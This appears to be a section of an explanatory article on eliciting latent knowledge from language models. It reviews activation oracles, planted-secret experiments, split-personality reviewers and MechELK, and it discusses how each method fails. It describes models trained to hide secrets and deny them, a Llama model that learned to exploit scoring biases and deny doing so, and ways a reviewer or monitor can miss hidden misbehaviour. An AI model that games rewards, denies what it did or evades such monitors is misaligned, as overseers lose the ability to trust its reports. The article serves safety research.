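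A separate test checked whether each model had learned its secret. The gender model, for example, had to choose between two answers to questions where the right choice depended on the user's gender. The trained models did much better than the originals, and about as well as originals that had been told the secret. This test resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard because the model has to act on what it knows.

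A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from a conversation, with or without readings from the secret-keeping model's activations. The readings usually helped in ordinary conversations. Readings from the original model, which had no secret, mostly didn't help, so the useful signal came from the planted knowledge.

The readings were less useful when someone asked the model for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a request without computing anything about the secret, in which case its activations may not contain it. A reporter that reads one latent state can't report everything stored in the network's weights.

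Using text alone often worked better. When the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let it continue, the guesser succeeded over 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction secrets. Success on those secrets is therefore weak evidence that a method can find knowledge that never appears in the model's output.

### Asking an activation oracle

Karvonen and colleagues built activation oracles, which are copies of a language model trained further to answer questions about another model's activations. This training used about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the other model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations. The oracles trained only on activations from the original model and were then tested on versions of it that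 had since learned a secret.

| Test | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% (best earlier interpretability method) |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% (best earlier interpretability method) |
| Facts about invented people | About 14% | About 5% (copy without oracle training) |

An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35% on the invented people. These are real gains, and unlike most older methods, the oracles don't need adjusting for each task. But an oracle that gets a secret word wrong four times in five is a poor guide for anyone who can't check its answers. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and aren't trained to express doubt.

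The test with invented people also shows how hard it is to establish what a model knows. The models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but scored close to chance on yes-or-no versions. By the coherence standard, the models may not have had stable beliefs for the oracle to report.

These tests check whether a method can report facts that aren't in the text and that the model won't state. They don't check steadiness, which would require changing what a person would believe without changing the model's representation of the fact.

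### Do the answers come from the activations?

An oracle is also a capable language model, so it may be able to answer without the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with earlier methods for turning activations into words. On factual questions, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text, the best method for Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time. The same model did equally well when given only the text. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the best method's on most question types.

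They then taught a target model facts about invented people with invented attributes, and the two methods they tested extracted none of them. When they instead taught the facts only to the model reading the target, that reader gave 12% to 50% of them correctly, depending on the method and the type of fact. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the target had never learned any of those values, so the answers had to come from the reader.

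This is the same kind of failure as a human simulator, because the reporter recovers the predictor's input and works out its own answer from it. Every test of such a method therefore needs a baseline that is given only the text. The oracles had never learned the facts about the invented people, so their results on those people suggest that they do sometimes recover more than the input.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that released oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong, then confidently make things up when pressed for detail. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two, recorded activations from the earlier part, and asked questions about the later part that the earlier text didn't easily answer. Together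 with several smaller changes, this raised a chance-corrected benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435 and a measure of avoiding made-up details from 68.8% to 84.6%. They still describe the gains in capability as marginal.

Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle can have useful information that its yes-or-no answers don't show. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But it leaned more towards "yes" when "yes" was correct, and ranking cases by this leaning gave an AUROC of 0.83. Turning the ranking into alarms requires a cut-off, and the SmartVault's owner has no labelled examples of hidden thefts to use in choosing one.

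Asking several times can filter out guesses. On the secret-word task, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3% when an answer counted only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed on it, but just 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Repetition wouldn't expose a human simulator, which makes the same mistake every time.

### Training a second persona

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) add a reviewer to the model itself. The reviewer is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The model first answers with the adapter off, so the reviewer does not affect the answer. This meets the original requirement that a solution leave the model's ordinary performance intact. Developers then switch the adapter on and ask whether the answer contained any misbehaviour.

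The test uses a version of Llama 3.3 70B that learned to exploit invented biases in the system that scored its answers, and to deny doing so. One bias favours answers that mention the populations of countries. The model exploited a bias in half of the answers under review.

| Reviewer | Exploits caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no adapter | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
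| Original Llama, reading the text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter on from the start of the text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The original Llama is the most useful comparison because it shows how much an outsider could infer from the text. The adapter did much better and often named the invented bias, even though none of its training examples contained those biases. This is good evidence that it used knowledge held in the model.

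However, the most accurate version doesn't read the states that produced the answer. Its adapter is on from the start, so the model processes the whole conversation again with altered weights and may detect an exploit by rereading the answer. Only the version whose adapter switches on for the review reads the original states. It averaged 84.8%, or 87.3% with different training data. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best result from two to four ways of asking for the review.

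A reviewer trained this way could also learn to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote its training reviews. Dietz and colleagues recognise that if Claude had seen only the answers, imitating an outside reviewer would be the easiest strategy to learn. They therefore showed Claude answers given to the same task under neutral instructions and under instructions designed to encourage misbehaviour. This makes imitation harder but doesn't rule it out, just as truthful labels for a few staged thefts don't rule out a reporter that imitates a better-informed person.

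The method did very badly on made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent a statistic as false when it makes one up. If so, there was no hidden knowledge to elicit, but we can't tell from the score alone whether that was the reason or the method failed.

The experiment doesn't test the responsiveness condition, because it doesn't change the model's internal representation of what it did to see whether the review changes too.

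### A method that starts with the answer

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, describe a method with three stages, each of which works on a question with a known set of possible answers:

1. *Locate.* Compare the model's activations for the correct answer with those for the wrong answers, and find the layer and features that matter most.
2. *Verify.* Nudge each feature up and down, and keep those that make the correct answer more likely.
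3. *Elicit.* Add the remaining features to the activations and record the model's new answer.

MechELK scored between 79.6% and 87.4% across six combinations of model and benchmark, one of them based on quirky models, while contrast-consistent search scored between 65.9% and 81.2%. The paper gives averages of 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for contrast-consistent search, but the six results it lists average 83.4% and 74.0%.

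The bigger problem is that MechELK can't look for the correct answer until someone supplies it. Suppose a diamond has been stolen, but its owner enters "there" as the correct answer. The second stage would keep features that make "there" more likely, and the third could push the model into saying it. An obvious control is to supply wrong answers and measure how often the method "elicits" them, but none of the paper's five baselines does this. Without that control, a high score may mean only that the method can steer a model towards an answer someone has already chosen.

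Park and colleagues test whether a feature affects the output, which is part of the use standard. They don't test a way to get answers that the questioner doesn't have, which is what ELK most needs.

### What a planted secret can't show

A planted secret may be unusually easy to find. In an early version of their work, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made interpretability methods look unrealistically effective. The researchers fixed this, but caution that all their secrets come from a single round of training. Knowledge a model builds up over long and varied training may be spread more widely through the network.

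Experimenters also plant secrets that people already have words for, so these experiments don't test whether a method can handle an ontology mismatch.

ELK can also fail without the model concealing anything. A model trained to keep a secret has learned to deny what it knows, so removing the denial may be enough to get the answer. This wouldn't work on a human simulator, because its training never required it to use the predictor's knowledge of the room in the first place.

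Activation oracles had another advantage in these tests because they were trained to read the model before it acquired its secret. If a model works something out during its main training, developers may not have an earlier, otherwise identical copy to train the oracle on.

Experiments with tampered measurements avoid most of these problems because the model acquires its knowledge by learning to predict, but the experimenter can't independently check what it knows. An experimenter who plants a fact can be more certain that the model knows it, but has less reason to expect the result to carry over to facts the model learned by itself.

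Even a perfectly realistic test would measure average performance. If Split Personality Training's best results carried over to 10,000 plans, 100 of them hidden thefts, it would miss about three thefts and raise about 465 false alarms. The experiment also used a fixed set of answers, which nobody had searched for ones that would fool the reviewer, whereas the vault's search might find plans that do.

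Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a method always works. If a method made no mistakes on 2,000 randomly chosen hidden thefts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail on about 1,500 of a million such thefts, leaving those for the search to find.
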